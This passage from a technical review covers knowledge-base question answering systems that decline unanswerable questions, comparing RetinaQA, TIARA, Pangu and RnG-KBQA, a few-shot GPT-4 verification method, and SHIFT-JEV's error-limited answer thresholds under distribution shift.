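Faldu, Bhattacharya and Mausam (2024) designed *RetinaQA* for both kinds of gap. It finds some candidate queries by following stored facts from the question's entities. It builds others by filling the blanks in a query outline with suitable relations, which works even if the facts are missing. A T5 model then scores the complete queries, and the system declines to answer if the best score is below a threshold.

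The next table compares four systems that trained on both answerable and unanswerable questions and used such a threshold. The last column gives credit for correctly returning no answer, whatever the reason:

| System | Answerable: right query | Unanswerable: right response | Unanswerable: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RnG-KBQA | 68.1 | 67.2 | 89.8 |
| TIARA | 67.0 | 66.7 | 91.2 |
| Pangu | 71.6 | 55.0 | 80.3 |
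| RetinaQA | 75.2 | 82.1 | 92.4 |

TIARA and RnG-KBQA nearly always returned no answer when a question had none, but often for the wrong reason. The reason matters to whoever maintains the knowledge base, because adding a missing fact is a different job from adding a missing relation. Pangu builds queries only by following stored facts, so it found the right query for about 1% of the questions with a missing fact, compared with 76% for RetinaQA.

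Making a system decline unanswerable questions can lower its scores on answerable ones. RetinaQA's threshold raised its share of correct responses to unanswerable questions from 40.1% to 82.1%, but lowered its F1 on answerable ones from 81.0 to 77.9. Training on unanswerable questions can lower F1 more than a threshold does, and most of the loss can be on unfamiliar questions. Before any threshold was applied, this training reduced TIARA's F1 on answerable questions by four points when they were i.i.d. and by almost 16 when they involved unseen schema items. TIARA had apparently learned to treat some unfamiliar relations as missing.

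Distribution shift also affects how well a system declines to answer. RetinaQA responded correctly to 89.9% of unanswerable questions when the missing items resembled those in training, and to 75.2% when the kinds of missing item were new.

*Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* (Sawhney, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) tackles the same problem with 100 labelled examples. It adapts FuSIC-KBQA, which retries after an empty result on the assumption that every question has an answer. In the adapted version, an empty result is only a warning. GPT-4 also translates each query back into a question and checks whether that question means the same as the original.

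In about 100 cases the researchers reviewed by hand, this check was right 93.6% of the time. Removing it lowered F1 from 90 to 48 on 50 unanswerable questions. F1 also fell from 57.0 to 47.7 on 50 answerable questions, but that could be noise in a sample that small. Readable queries therefore have a measured benefit when a program reads them.

### Thresholds with an error limit

The methods above rank answers by confidence but don't determine the threshold for answering. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, set this threshold aiming for at most 10% of the answers given to be wrong. Their models choose from a list of options, as in a multiple-choice exam or a system that sorts customers' messages.

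The procedure tries thresholds on labelled questions, from the strictest to the most lenient. For each one it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, with 90% confidence, and stops at the first threshold whose limit is 10% or more. A threshold that lets through 100 questions, for example, passes with five errors but fails with six. The guarantee holds with 90% confidence, but like the margin of error on an i.i.d. test, it covers only questions from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

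The researchers therefore counted how often the error rate exceeded 10% on shifted questions, which included exam questions, rarer categories and lists with the correct option removed. With a learned confidence score, the rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. With the model's highest probability as the score and the same procedure for setting the threshold, it exceeded 10% in 5 to 15. The full guarantee would have allowed about three failures in 27, so the learned score came close to meeting it.

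That score was trained partly on errors from two datasets outside the main training set and the shifted tests, much like Kamath and colleagues' calibrator. The models were small, with about 4 billion parameters or fewer, and most tasks involved sorting text into categories. A system can also stay under an error limit by answering very few questions, so developers choosing between such methods need to compare the share of questions each one answers as well as its failures.
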